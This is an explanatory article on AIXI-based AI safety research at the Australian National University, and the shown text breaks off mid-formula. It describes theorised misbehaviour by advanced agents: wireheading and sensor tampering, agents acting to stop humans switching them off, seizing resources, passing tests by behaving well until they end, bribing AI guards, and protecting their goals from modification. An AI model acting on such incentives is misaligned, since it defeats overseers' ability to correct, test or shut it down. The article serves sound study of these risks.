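# AI safety research on AIXI at the Australian National University

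## AIXI and the research group in Canberra

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent. It starts with no particular knowledge of its surroundings, considers every hypothesis about them that a computer program could express, gives more weight to the simpler ones, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Marcus Hutter, a German computer scientist, proposed the model in 2000 at IDSIA, an AI institute in Switzerland, and developed it in a 2005 book. No computer can run AIXI exactly. In *Universal artificial intelligence*, Everitt and Hutter (2018) present the theory around AIXI as a foundation for AI, much as the universal Turing machine is a foundation for computer science.

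Hutter later became a professor at the Australian National University (ANU) in Canberra. From the early 2010s, some of his students there also used AIXI to work out how a very capable reward-seeking machine could go wrong. They asked when such an agent would take control of its own reward signal, rewrite its goals, or destroy itself while exploring. Their answers are mostly theorems, and readers need a few technical terms to follow them.

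### Actions, percepts and value

The agent and its environment take turns. At each time step $t$, the agent outputs an action $a_t$, and the environment returns a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a numerical reward $r_t$. In his Canberra doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, and its observations come from cameras and other sensors. The reward comes from a human supervisor, or from a module that checks whether the robot has reached a preset goal. Much of the safety work concerns this source of reward, because the supervisor or module is part of the world and the robot might be able to interfere with it.

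The history, written $h_{<t}$, is the list of all actions and percepts so far. A policy $\pi$ is a rule that turns any history into a choice of next action, possibly a random one. An environment $\nu$ is a rule that turns a history and an action into probabilities for the next percept. The true environment, which the agent does not know, is written $\mu$.

Most research on reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) assumes a Markov decision process, in which the latest observation contains everything the agent needs to choose well. Atari games come close, because the last four frames show nearly everything that matters. The player can also start again after losing. General reinforcement learning doesn't assume that the agent can see everything relevant or recover from its mistakes. A shopper in a supermarket has to remember what is missing at home, and a robot that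 drives off a cliff can't try again. Leike's setting therefore allows infinitely many hidden states, as well as traps, which are situations from which the agent can never recover the reward it could have had. The remaining technical assumptions are mild. The sets of actions and percepts are finite, and rewards lie between 0 and 1.

An agent that runs forever might collect an infinite total reward, which would make policies impossible to compare. A discount function solves this by giving the reward at each step a weight $\gamma_t$, chosen so that the weights have a finite sum. The usual choice is geometric, $\gamma_t = \gamma^t$ for some fixed $\gamma$ below 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, all but one percent of the total weight falls within the next 459 steps, so the agent effectively plans about that far ahead. In Leike's version, the reward at step $k$ has the same weight $\gamma_k$ no matter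 when the agent considers it, so the passage of time alone never gives the agent a reason to abandon its plan.

The value of a policy is the discounted reward it can expect from now on:

$$V^{\pi}_{\nu}(h_{<t}) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\Big[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k r_k \,\Big|\, h_{<t}\Big], \qquad \Gamma_t=\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma_k.$$

The expectation is over everything that could happen if the agent follows $\pi$ in environment $\nu$. Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the result between 0 and 1. If the agent knew $\mu$, it could find the policy with the highest value by calculation alone, given unlimited computing power. But it has to learn $\mu$ while acting in it, and sometimes it can learn what an action does only by taking it.

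### How AIXI chooses

Hutter's construction begins with a countable class $\mathcal{M}$ of candidate environments. For AIXI, this class contains every computable environment, and also environments whose probabilities a program can only approximate from below. The construction assumes that the true environment is in the class. Leike considers this a weak assumption because current physics gives no sign that the universe is incomputable.

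Each candidate then receives a starting weight of $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$, the Kolmogorov complexity of $\nu$, is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes $\nu$ on some fixed general-purpose computer. Each extra bit halves the weight. These starting weights are called the universal prior, which goes back to Ray Solomonoff's work on prediction in the 1960s. Hutter writes in *Research Projects of Marcus Hutter* that the idea quantifies both Occam's maxim to prefer simple explanations and Epicurus's maxim to keep every explanation that fits the evidence.

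The agent predicts with the weighted average of all candidates, the Bayesian mixture $\xi$ (the Greek letter xi, which gives AIXI the second half of its name):

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)=\sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w_\nu\;\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t).$$

After each percept, AIXI multiplies each candidate's weight by the probability that candidate assigned to the percept, then divides by the probability the mixture assigned to it. Candidates that predicted the percept well gain weight and the others lose it. If a candidate assigned the percept zero probability, its weight drops to zero.

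AIXI chooses its actions by following the policy with the highest value in the mixture, $\arg\max_\pi V^{\pi}_{\xi}$. Finding this policy requires searching a tree of possible futures up to the horizon. The search averages over the percepts that might follow each action and assumes that the agent takes the best next action after each percept. Aslanides's *AIXIjs*, an online introduction with demonstrations that run in a browser, describes this as minimax, the textbook method for chess, extended to worlds with chance. The agent explores when the search finds that information gained now will increase later reward by more than the reward given up to get it, and it has no separate rule telling it to explore.

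### A worked example

In a simplified example, an agent has two buttons and acts for ten steps, with rewards at every step counting equally. It considers only three possible environments, whose description lengths are invented. The left button gives a reward of 0.5 in all three, but the right button's reward differs between them.

| Environment | Description length | Weight | Share of belief | Right button pays | Ten-step total if the agent tries right first |
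|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dud | 2 bits | 1/4 | 4/7 | 0 | 4.5 |
| Jackpot | 3 bits | 1/8 | 2/7 | 1 | 10 |
| Trap | 4 bits | 1/16 | 1/7 | 0, after which both buttons pay 0 for good | 0 |

Pressing left ten times earns exactly 5. Pressing right first, and then doing whatever is best given the result, earns on average 4/7 × 4.5 + 2/7 × 10 + 1/7 × 0, or about 5.43, so the agent presses right. If the reward is 0, that rules out Jackpot, and the shares of the other two become 4/5 for Dud and 1/5 for Trap. The agent then presses left. A reward of 0.5 means it is in Dud, and a reward of 0 means it is in Trap, where all nine presses after the first earn nothing.

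The agent calculated correctly. It accepted a one-in-seven chance, by its own estimate, of losing all future reward because trying right first had the higher expected reward. With three steps instead of ten, trying right first has the lower expected reward (1.43 against 1.5), so the agent presses left until the end and never learns which environment it is in. The choice also depends on the prior. If Trap had the two-bit description and Dud the four-bit one, trying right first would be worth 3.5, and even the ten-step agent would never press right.

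The cautious agent's forecasts for the left button are perfect. Leike proves more generally that if the true environment is in the class, the value that the mixture assigns to the agent's policy converges to that policy's real value. The theorem does not cover actions the agent never takes, so it does not guarantee that the policy is a good one.

### Why no computer can run it

No computer could run AIXI, however fast, because no program can compute $K$ for every input, let alone sum over an infinite class of environments. Leike showed that AIXI is not even limit computable, a weaker requirement. A quantity is limit computable if some program can keep revising its answer and eventually settle on the right one, even if nobody watching could tell that it had settled. For any fixed margin, however small, a limit computable policy can come within that margin of the best value, so AIXI can be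 approximated in principle, though doing so is hopeless in practice. AIXI also assumes that its environment is computable. Since AIXI itself is not, it cannot consider a world that contains a second AIXI.

### An ideal agent as a subject for safety research

Leike observed in 2016 that the learning algorithms of the day did not seize control of their own reward mechanisms because they were not intelligent enough to understand those mechanisms. Experiments on weak agents can therefore miss a problem that appears only in more capable ones. AIXI has unlimited computation and the widest class of hypotheses anyone knows how to write down. When a proof shows it doing something its designers would not want, the fault has to lie in the goal, the prior, or the way the reward reaches the agent, rather than in limited intelligence.

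The other attraction of AIXI is that its theory allows for mistakes that cannot be undone. Many standard guarantees in reinforcement learning assume ergodicity, roughly that the agent can get from any state to any other and so can always recover. An accident that kills the agent, or the people around it, contradicts that assumption. Everitt and Hutter stress that the theory of AIXI does not need it, and add that the theory permits formal results about the motivations of AI systems. Such results are possible because everything AIXI does follows from one maximisation. To learn whether it has a motive to disable a sensor, one can compare the value of policies that do so with the value of policies that do not.

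This work is far removed from the machines that people build. Leike responded by treating AIXI as "descriptive rather than prescriptive", meaning that it is an abstraction of a future strong AI (his term for a machine that surpasses humans in every area) that leaves out the details of learning and planning, and is not a guide to building one. The engineering record supported this view. The best-known approximation, MC-AIXI-CTW, replaces the class of all computable environments with a much smaller one and the full search with random sampling of futures. It can play simple games, but by 2016 neural networks easily outperformed it.

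Hutter planned to implement AIXItl, a version of AIXI that considers only programs up to a set length and running time, and to try it on difficult problems, according to his page of research projects, which covers the years to 2010. Leike objected that AIXItl does not approach AIXI as those limits grow, and that it depends on a further arbitrary choice, the axioms it uses to prove that one program is better than another.

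The descriptive reading is easier to defend, but it still assumes that a strong AI, however it is built, will behave roughly like an agent that maximises expected reward under sensible beliefs. A theorem about AIXI is relevant to a real system to the extent that this assumption holds. The model also places the agent outside its environment, interacting with it only through actions and percepts, which makes the model awkward for studying agents that tamper with themselves.

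### The theses

The sequence of theses begins in Switzerland with Legg (2008), who asked in *Machine super intelligence* when the behaviour of universal agents becomes optimal, and ended by discussing the wider implications of superintelligence. In Canberra, Lattimore set aside how much computation an agent needs and asked, in *Theory of general reinforcement learning*, which classes of environment make learning possible. Learning is impossible in some extreme cases. Leike's definitions draw heavily on Lattimore's work. In *Generic Reinforcement Learning Beyond Small MDPs*, Daswani instead worked on agents that run on real computers. These agents compress long histories into a manageable set of states, and one outperformed MC-AIXI-CTW at a version of Pac-Man in which the player sees only part of the maze.

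None of these three is mainly about safety. Judging by its title, neither is Leike's thesis, but its proof that a badly chosen prior can ruin AIXI matters a good deal to the safety argument. *Towards Safe Artificial General Intelligence* (Everitt, 2019) is entirely about safety and includes designs that remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Leike and Everitt overlapped as students and contributed equally to a paper they wrote together in 2015. Leike's acknowledgements also thank Daswani, Aslanides and Daniel Filan as fellow students. Hutter and Leike supervised Filan's honours thesis on the speed prior, which is related to the universal prior but also penalises programs for taking a long time to run.

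Two later doctoral theses continued this line of research. Majeed (2021), in *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning*, studied how such agents could scale. Catt (2022), in *On the Foundations of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, worked mostly on the mathematics, including machine-checked proofs about Kolmogorov complexity. Catt's thesis also contains safety results about why agents that explore enough to become optimal eventually come to harm, and how a human mentor can help.

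| Year | Author | Degree | Safety or tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Legg | PhD, University of Lugano | Tools, with a closing discussion of superintelligence |
| 2013 | Lattimore | PhD, ANU | Tools: limits of learning |
| 2015 | Daswani | PhD, ANU | Tools: practical agents |
| 2015 | Filan | Honours, ANU | Tools: the speed prior |
| 2016 | Aslanides | Master's, ANU | Tools: software for small experiments |
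| 2016 | Leike | PhD, ANU | Tools, with direct consequences for safety |
| 2018 (ProQuest lists 2019) | Everitt | PhD, ANU | Safety |
| 2021 | Majeed | PhD, ANU | Tools: abstraction |
| 2022 | Catt | PhD, ANU | Mostly tools, some safety |

Much of the safety work appeared in co-authored papers, so a list of theses understates it. The research also continued after Hutter left. According to *HomePage of Marcus Hutter*, he moved to DeepMind in London in 2019 and keeps an honorary chair at ANU. The page also lists a new textbook on the theory and a keynote talk, "ASI Safety via AIXI", both from 2024. His 2025 papers, listed on dblp's *Marcus Hutter* page, include one with Cole Wyeth on value under ignorance in universal AI and "RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do", written with Michael Cohen, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

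## Agents that take control of their reward signal

AIXI's reward must reach it through a physical channel, such as a supervisor's keyboard, a camera, a cable or a place in a computer's memory. If the agent can tamper with that channel, it can get more reward by fixing the signal at its maximum than by doing any task as intended. Researchers call this wireheading. Aslanides defines it as an agent taking direct control of its reward signal or its sensors, and adds that it is, almost by definition, rational for an agent that only maximises reward.

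Wireheading differs from an honest mistake. If a chess agent's camera misreads a lost position as a win, the agent holds a false belief that it did nothing to cause, and a better camera would fix the error. A wireheading agent may know that it has lost the game and that its sensor will report a win. It chooses that outcome because it maximises what the sensor reports. Wireheading also differs from self-modification, in which an agent rewrites its own policy or utility function. A wireheading agent keeps its goal and changes the evidence about how well it is doing.

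### From rats to the delusion box

The word "wireheading" recalls experiments on rats. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner placed electrodes in rats' brains and let them switch on a weak current by pressing a lever. When the electrode was in certain regions, the rats pressed the lever over and over, although they got no other reward.

Hutter remarked in his 2005 book that AIXI might do something similar by hacking into its own reward feedback. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar argument about AIXI. As Dixon-Luinenburg (2020) summarises it on the online forum LessWrong, an agent that controls its reward channel will not do what its users are trying to train it to do.

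The Canberra group inherited its formal model from Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*. The paper gave an AIXI-like agent a "delusion box", meaning any mechanism that lets the agent alter its inputs before it receives them. Each action has two parts. One part acts on the world as usual, and the other is a small program that the box applies to the inputs from the world. At the start, the box leaves these inputs unchanged. Because the box covers all of the agent's observations, the model describes a broader form of wireheading than tampering with the reward alone.

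Ring and Orseau asked which of four agents would use the box. For the reward-maximising agent, a short calculation gives the answer. Let $p$ be the probability the agent assigns to having a working box, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects per step if it has one but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth more than $p$, because with probability $p$ the agent collects the full reward of 1 at every step. Leaving it alone is worth less than $p\bar r + (1-p)$, which generously assumes full reward in every world without a box. The agent therefore starts using the box, at the latest, when

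$$p > \frac{1}{2-\bar r}.$$

Earning more reward from honest work delays the agent's switch to the box but doesn't prevent it. The agent needs to be about 67% sure that the box works if honest work earns 0.5 per step, and about 91% sure if it earns 0.9.

The goal-seeking agent gets utility once, when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and it prefers to get there sooner. If real success would take longer, it programs the box to display the shortest series of observations that counts as success. The prediction-seeking agent gets utility for each correct forecast of its next input, so it makes the box produce a sequence that it can forecast perfectly. Both agents stop seeing their real environment, whereas the reward maximiser can overwrite its reward and leave the rest of its observations as they are.

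Only the knowledge-seeking agent leaves the box alone in the long run. It tries to rule out as many candidate environments as possible, and observations that it wrote itself give it no information about the world outside the box. Ring and Orseau, who argued for these results but did not fully prove them, concluded that such an agent might be the best basis for artificial general intelligence. But the agent avoids the problem because it has no reward signal, which also leaves people with no way to set it a task.

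They also considered environments that can overwrite the agent's program. In a simplified case with only two possible programs, the best reward-maximising agent behaves exactly like an agent that aims only to preserve its own program, because full reward is certain as long as the program that controls the box survives. An agent that has captured its reward therefore still has a reason to act in the world to remove threats to itself.

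### Utility agents and value learning

One way to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward signal is to have it maximise something else. In 2012, Bill Hibbard proposed giving the agent a utility function over states of the world, as represented in the agent's own model. A chess agent of this kind would assign 1 to positions in which it has won and −1 to positions in which it has lost. Tampering with the camera does not move the pieces, so the agent has no reason to do it. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) compares this with the philosopher Robert Nozick's thought experiment about a machine that gives its users the most pleasant delusions possible. Unlike a reward maximiser, a utility agent would not enter the machine.

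Giving an agent a utility function instead of a reward signal prevents tampering only for some utility functions. Everitt and Hutter proved that a utility agent has no motive to tamper if its utility depends only on the part of the world outside its sensors. But the sensors are also part of the world, so a utility function can depend on what they report. An agent whose utility is the number its sensor reports will wirehead, as a reward maximiser does.

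Someone also has to write the utility function, which is feasible for chess but very hard for a goal like making people happy. Because the function takes the agent's internal representation of the world as input, designers who can't read that representation, as with a neural network, may not know how to define the function. The agent's model of the world also has to be accurate, though *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* argues that an agent with a bad model faces much simpler dangers than wireheading, just as a person who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair.

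With value learning, which Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011, designers do not have to specify the agent's utility function. The agent treats the true utility function as unknown, infers it from what it observes, and tries to maximise it. Inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers people's goals from their behaviour, is a concrete version. But the agent still receives its evidence through sensors. If it controls them, it can fabricate evidence for a utility function that is easy to satisfy, and then satisfy that one. Everitt and Hutter call this indirect wireheading.

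### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter's proposal, value reinforcement learning, keeps the reward signal but treats it as evidence about the true utility function. Their model covers one action followed by one reward. The action $a$ leads to a state $s$, which includes the condition of the agent's sensors. A person or program that knows the true utility function $u^*$ examines the state and issues the true reward, called the inner reward, $\check r = u^*(s)$. The agent sees only the observed reward, $r = d_s(\check r)$, where the function $d_s$ describes how the sensors change the inner reward. Accurate sensors leave it unchanged, while a sensor stuck at 1 turns every inner reward into 1.

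The agent has two sets of beliefs. The first, $B$, concerns what will happen: $B(s \mid a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads to state $s$, and $B(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the sensors will then show $r$. The second, $C$, concerns what is good. It starts from a prior $C(u)$ over possible utility functions, and this implies a forecast $C(r \mid s)$, the total probability of the utility functions that give state $s$ the value $r$. When the agent observes $r$ in state $s$, it discards every utility function that gives $s$ a different value and rescales the rest, which yields $C(u \mid s,r)$. The value of an action is its expected utility after this learning:

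$$V(a)=\sum_{s} B(s\mid a)\sum_{r} B(r\mid s)\sum_{u} u(s)\,C(u\mid s,r).$$

At this stage, the agent still behaves exactly like an ordinary reward maximiser. After it observes a reward of $r$, every utility function consistent with that observation gives the state the value $r$, so expected utility equals observed reward.

The remedy is to restrict which actions the agent may take. An action is consistency-preserving if, in every state it could lead to, $B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$ for every reward $r$, where $B$ is the agent's forecast of the sensor reading and $C$ is its forecast of how good the state really is. Everitt and Hutter assume that the two forecasts agree whenever the sensors are accurate. A sensor stuck at 1 normally breaks the agreement, because $B$ gives a reading of 1 probability 1, while $C$ gives it only the total probability of the utility functions that rate the state that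 highly. The designers need only query the agent's beliefs, without listing the possible forms of tampering or finding the sensors inside the agent's representation of the world.

The proof that this removes the motive to wirehead is short. For a permitted action, take the agent's belief in some utility function $u$ after it sees the reward, and average over the rewards it expects to see:

$$\sum_r C(u\mid s,r)\,B(r\mid s)=C(u)\sum_r C(r\mid s,u)\,\frac{B(r\mid s)}{C(r\mid s)}=C(u).$$

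$B(r\mid s)$ cancels against $C(r\mid s)$, and the remaining probabilities sum to 1. The agent therefore can't expect, on average, to move its beliefs about what is good in any particular direction, a condition close to a principle that Everitt and Hutter took from Stuart Armstrong. Substituting this into the value of an action gives

$$V(a)=\sum_{s,u}B(s\mid a)\,C(u)\,u(s).$$

The observed reward no longer appears in the formula for an action's value, so the agent can't raise that value by changing what its sensors report. It can still learn from the reward it receives. Everitt and Hutter compare this to checking a fridge for milk. You learn whether there is milk when you look inside, not when you decide to look. Wireheading would be like opening the fridge while holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes.

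### The chess example

Everitt and Hutter illustrate the theorem with a chess agent that can reach either a neutral position or a loss. The agent considers two utility functions, both of which assign 0 to the neutral position. The true one, $u_1$, assigns −1 to a loss, while the other, $u_2$, assigns it 1. The agent's prior assigns more probability to $u_1$, with $C(u_1)=2/3$ and $C(u_2)=1/3$.

| Action | Value without the constraint | Value with the constraint |
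|---|---|---|
| Neutral position, honest sensor | 0 | 0 |
| Loss, honest sensor | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Loss, sensor fixed at 1 | 1 | Not permitted |

Without the constraint, the agent loses on purpose and fixes its sensor at 1. A reward of 1 after a loss is impossible under $u_1$, so the agent becomes certain of $u_2$, under which a loss is worth 1. The agent does this because $u_2$ is easier to satisfy, even though it was the less likely goal.

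The constraint blocks this plan because, in the lost position with the rigged sensor, $B$ assigns probability 1 to a reward of 1, while $C$ assigns it only 1/3. The agent could still lose without rigging the sensor, but the value of doing so is 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so it prefers the neutral position.

Everitt and Hutter add that a sensor fixed at 0, or one that reverses the sign of the reward, would also pass the test. By their own definition, this is true only in the neutral position, where the inner reward is 0 and both sensors leave it at 0. After a loss, reversing the sign swaps the probabilities 2/3 and 1/3, so the forecasts no longer match. The constraint is therefore a little stricter than they suggest, but this doesn't affect the conclusion.

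They also ran a small simulation with 20 states, combining five conditions of the world with four kinds of sensor: honest, sign-reversing, stuck at −3 and stuck at 3. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent first had to infer $C$ from $B$, using two states whose sensors were known to be honest. Its reward predictions in those states show how much weight it should give each utility function. This recovered the prior over ten candidate functions with high precision. Under most settings, the only actions that then passed the test led to states with honest sensors. The simulation shows that the method can work when there are few candidate functions and a couple of states are known to have honest sensors.

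### Where the guarantee runs out

The theorem covers a single action and a single reward. A real agent acts many times, and what it learns at one step changes what it tries to achieve at the next. Everitt and Hutter left this case open, but they explained why designers shouldn't simply build an agent that maximises the final formula above and updates $C$ between steps. At each step, such an agent would pursue its current guess about the utility function, so it would have a reason to stop its later selves from learning a different one. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) addresses the problem for agents that learn as they act, and describes learning processes that an agent cannot influence. As an example of what can otherwise go wrong, it cites an algorithm that asks a user for a password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, which gives the algorithm a motive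 to reveal the password.

Everitt and Hutter also assume that $B$ and $C$ agree under honest sensors, and they have no general way to ensure this. Their constraint is also strict, because it must hold in every state to which the agent gives nonzero probability. An agent with AIXI's range of hypotheses gives almost every state some probability, so the constraint might rule out every action. They assume that at least one permitted action exists, and ask whether the condition could hold on average instead.

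Even when all its assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to corrupt its sensors. The agent might still corrupt them by accident, or someone else might. Everitt and Hutter consider accidents unlikely, because tampering usually takes deliberate effort, which an agent with nothing to gain won't make.

A more serious gap is that the candidate utility functions might include "the number my sensor reports", the function from the earlier discussion of utility agents. No observation can count against this function, because it agrees with every reward the agent sees, rigged or not. If it has enough weight in the prior, the agent may wirehead openly because it believes that doing so is good. Everitt and Hutter thought the weight might be small enough not to matter.

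### Why an advanced agent might test its reward channel

In 2022, Michael Cohen, Hutter and Michael Osborne argued in *Advanced artificial agents intervene in the provision of reward* that such hypotheses would matter a great deal. Cohen and Hutter's summary for general readers in The Conversation, *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, begins with a magic box that displays how good the world is as a number between 0 and 1. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The box is always right, so nobody can blame a bad outcome on a badly chosen measure of success.

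Two hypotheses explain all of the agent's past rewards equally well. Either the reward is the number on the box, or it is the number that the camera sees. An agent that believes the first will try to improve the world, while an agent that believes the second will try to control what is in front of the camera. Cohen, then a doctoral student at Oxford, went through the argument's six premises in a long interview, Hear This Idea's *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*:

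1. The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would.
2. It plans rationally under uncertainty, so it recognises when information is worth having.
3. It doesn't begin with an overwhelming bias towards the hypothesis that its designers intended.
4. Testing the hypotheses costs little compared with the reward at stake.
5. Some course of action open to the agent would give it lasting control over its reward.
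6. A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker opponent in any contest that it is possible to win.

An agent that fits this description would run an experiment, for example by placing a piece of paper with a different number on it between the box and the camera. Its reward would then match the number on the paper, which would refute the hypothesis about the box but not the one about the camera. From then on, the agent would try to keep a 1 in the camera's view for as long as possible.

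Cohen supports the claim about hypotheses with the example of an agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it has to work out early what earns points in each new game. He accepts that an agent trained for one narrow task might manage without this kind of reasoning. Some critics go further and argue, based on how training shapes agents, that trained agents need not pursue reward at all.

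Rational planning isn't inevitable, and Cohen has designed an agent that lacks it in the relevant sense. The agent assumes that the worst of the plausible models of the world is true, and it hands control to a human mentor when every option looks bad. Cohen claims that ordinary progress in reinforcement learning will produce rational planners unless someone deliberately builds something else.

Whether an agent seriously considers the camera hypothesis depends largely on its initial bias. Cohen agrees that a chess program would hardly consider the equivalent hypothesis, since "I get reward for winning" is far simpler than a theory about planet Earth and a computer that simulates a chess game. AIXI's prior gives a hypothesis that is ten bits longer about a thousandth of the weight. But an agent that works in the real world has to understand cameras and computers anyway, so the camera hypothesis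 takes few extra bits to state.

Cohen's interviewers suggested training the agent out of it by having the designers hold the paper up to the camera themselves a few times and press a button to signal that those rewards don't count. Cohen replied that the agent could then believe that its reward is what the camera sees whenever nobody is pressing the button. This hypothesis is slightly longer but still fits all the data. He thought enough such additions might make the hypothesis too complex for the agent to take seriously, and said he would like to see people study whether that could work.

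Whether a test is worthwhile depends on how far ahead the agent looks. Suppose the agent assigns the camera hypothesis a probability of 1 in 1,000, acting on it would bring an extra 0.1 reward per step if it is true, and testing it means giving up 1 unit of reward. The expected gain matches that loss after 10,000 steps. An agent that cares only about its next five rewards would never run the test, which is why Cohen sees short planning horizons as a possible safeguard. Short horizons need careful engineering, because an agent that counts rewards only until a timer rings might try to break the timer.

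The step from tampering to catastrophe relies on the last two premises. One of the interviewers, Fin, objected that changing a value in the computer's memory would be much easier than taking over the world, so a wireheading agent might stop there. Cohen answered that people would notice and switch the agent off, which would end its reward. A far-sighted agent benefits from a hack only if it can also keep people from undoing it. Ring and Orseau had reached a similar result with their survival agent. In The Conversation, Cohen and Hutter add that more energy can always reduce the remaining risk to the camera from asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans". The agent would therefore compete with people for all the usable energy on Earth.

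Cohen expects that any AI system capable enough to guard against an advanced agent would also have an incentive to take control of its own reward. The agent could offer to secure maximum reward for all the guards, and they would have no reason to refuse. This argument assumes that the guards also maximise long-term reward and satisfy the premises about testing. A guard that has a short horizon or only imitates people might not take the offer, though Cohen would say that such a guard is unlikely to be capable enough to stop the agent.

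The argument is valid in outline, but its strength depends on its premises about bias and power, which Cohen supports with plausibility arguments rather than measurements. He describes the argument as moving uncertainty about the future into the assumptions, where people can examine it piece by piece. Designers can also use the argument to see where to intervene. For example, Cohen has proposed sealing an agent in a room with its human operator and designing the agent to maximize only the rewards it receives before the door opens, so that no action available to it would give it control of the outside world within that time. LawZero's more recent profile, *Michael Cohen*, limits the finding to advanced systems that learn how the world works and use that knowledge for explicit long-range planning, and describes his research as a search for agents that violate the assumptions.

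### The proposal to prohibit such agents

In 2022 Cohen and Hutter raised the possibility of a ban on AI agents that use large amounts of computation to plan far ahead in environments they share with people. Cohen developed the idea in *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, published in *Science* in April 2024 with Noam Kolt, Yoshua Bengio, Gillian Hadfield and Stuart Russell. *Regulating advanced artificial agents* starts from the same incentive: if an advanced system aims to maximise its reward, and people may at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong reason to end their control over it. The paper extends the concern to all long-term planning agents, whether or not they learn from reward. It mainly recommends that developers not be permitted to build sufficiently capable agents of this kind, and that governments tightly control the resources needed to build them. It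 also proposes mandatory reporting.

They favour a prohibition over a safety test before release because no adequate test may exist. *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), an article from CHAI, the Berkeley research centre where Cohen worked, argues that testers can learn whether a system would escape human control only by giving it an opportunity to do so. A real opportunity is dangerous, and a fake one may tell them little because a capable agent could recognise the test and behave well until it is over.

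If this is right, good test results offer little reassurance, but the proposal is hard to check for the same reason. A regulator who doubts that an agent would ever take the camera hypothesis seriously cannot safely test this by building one. The case for a ban then rests on the theoretical argument and any evidence from weaker systems. A law would also need to define "sufficiently capable". *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025) cites the *Science* proposal, discusses which agents governments should regulate or prohibit, and, as its title indicates, proposes deciding by how autonomously an agent operates.

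## Agents that can rewrite their own goals

An agent that can edit its own source code could get a perfect score by replacing its goal with one that any outcome satisfies. According to an informal argument from 2008, a sufficiently intelligent agent would refuse to do this. The Canberra group formalized the argument and found that it held for only one of the three kinds of agent they defined.

### Why an agent might protect its goal

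The argument comes from the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives" that he expected in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. By a drive he meant a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it, and one of them is to protect the utility function from modification. In the transcript of his 2008 conference talk on the paper, Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, reasons roughly as follows:

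1. An intelligent system takes the actions most likely to achieve its goal.
2. Once it is powerful enough, those actions include changes to its own software and hardware.
3. Such a change affects everything the system does afterwards. A better algorithm helps forever, while a slightly altered goal does damage forever, as measured by the present goal.
4. The system can predict these effects, and it knows that its later versions will want to change themselves too.
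5. A later version with a different goal would pursue that goal instead.

The system should therefore improve its algorithms but keep its goal. A book-loving agent that let an arsonist edit its goal might end up burning books. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) adds the example of a chess robot that resists an update to make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

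Omohundro doubted that designers could forbid self-modification, since a capable system would treat any barrier as a problem to solve. If its designers gave it an aversion to changing its own code, it might build a second agent to run the changed version. It would be safer if the system did not want to make harmful changes. But that depends on the third and fourth steps of the argument, in which the system judges the future by its present goal and foresees what its changes will do, and intelligence alone does not guarantee that it will do either.

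### Choosing a new policy or a new utility function

In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (2016), Everitt, Filan and colleagues tested those two steps in general reinforcement learning. The paper grew out of a workshop funded by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. In their models, each action combines an ordinary action on the world, $\check a_t$, with a choice about the agent itself.

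With policy modification, the full action $a_t=(\check a_t,\pi_{t+1})$ includes the agent's next policy. The new policy $\pi_{t+1}$ then chooses the next action, including the policy after that. The agent selects policies by name, for example by the text of a program. Some policies must be left unnamed, because if every policy could choose any policy, the set of policies would have to be larger than itself.

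With utility modification, the action $a_t=(\check a_t,u_{t+1})$ includes the utility function $u_{t+1}$ that the agent acts to maximise from the next step. The agent can still choose any future policy this way, because every policy is optimal for some utility function, such as one that gives 1 when the latest action is what the policy prescribes and 0 otherwise.

Ordinary learning does not count as self-modification here, because a learning algorithm that responds differently to the same position after more experience still follows one fixed rule that maps histories to actions. However, a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its computer has changed its future policy.

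Everitt and colleagues also assume modification independence, which means that the agent's beliefs and all its possible utility functions depend only on world actions and percepts. Two histories that differ only in the agent's changes to itself therefore lead to the same forecasts and utilities. Under this assumption, designers can't rely on a utility function that punishes self-modification. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage, because penalizing all self-modification would also discourage useful changes, such as switching to faster code that behaves the same way.

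Modification independence is more restrictive for beliefs than it looks, since it excludes most of the exceptions that Omohundro listed. In one, which he credits to Carl Shulman, an agent adds a desire for revenge, even when revenge would harm the agent itself, and shows its new utility function to an opponent as a deterrent. In another, an agent gives up part of its goal because it would otherwise be destroyed. The assumption excludes both cases because what happens next depends on how the agent has modified itself. It also excludes a utility function that rewards the agent for storing a particular utility function. Omohundro's remaining exception is an agent that deletes part of a large utility function to save space, which cannot arise because storage uses no resources in the model.

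### Three ways to value the future

Write $h$ for the history so far and $h'$ for the history after the next action and percept. $Q$ is the value of an action, and $V$ is the value of letting a policy choose from then on. The three value functions are:

$$\begin{aligned}
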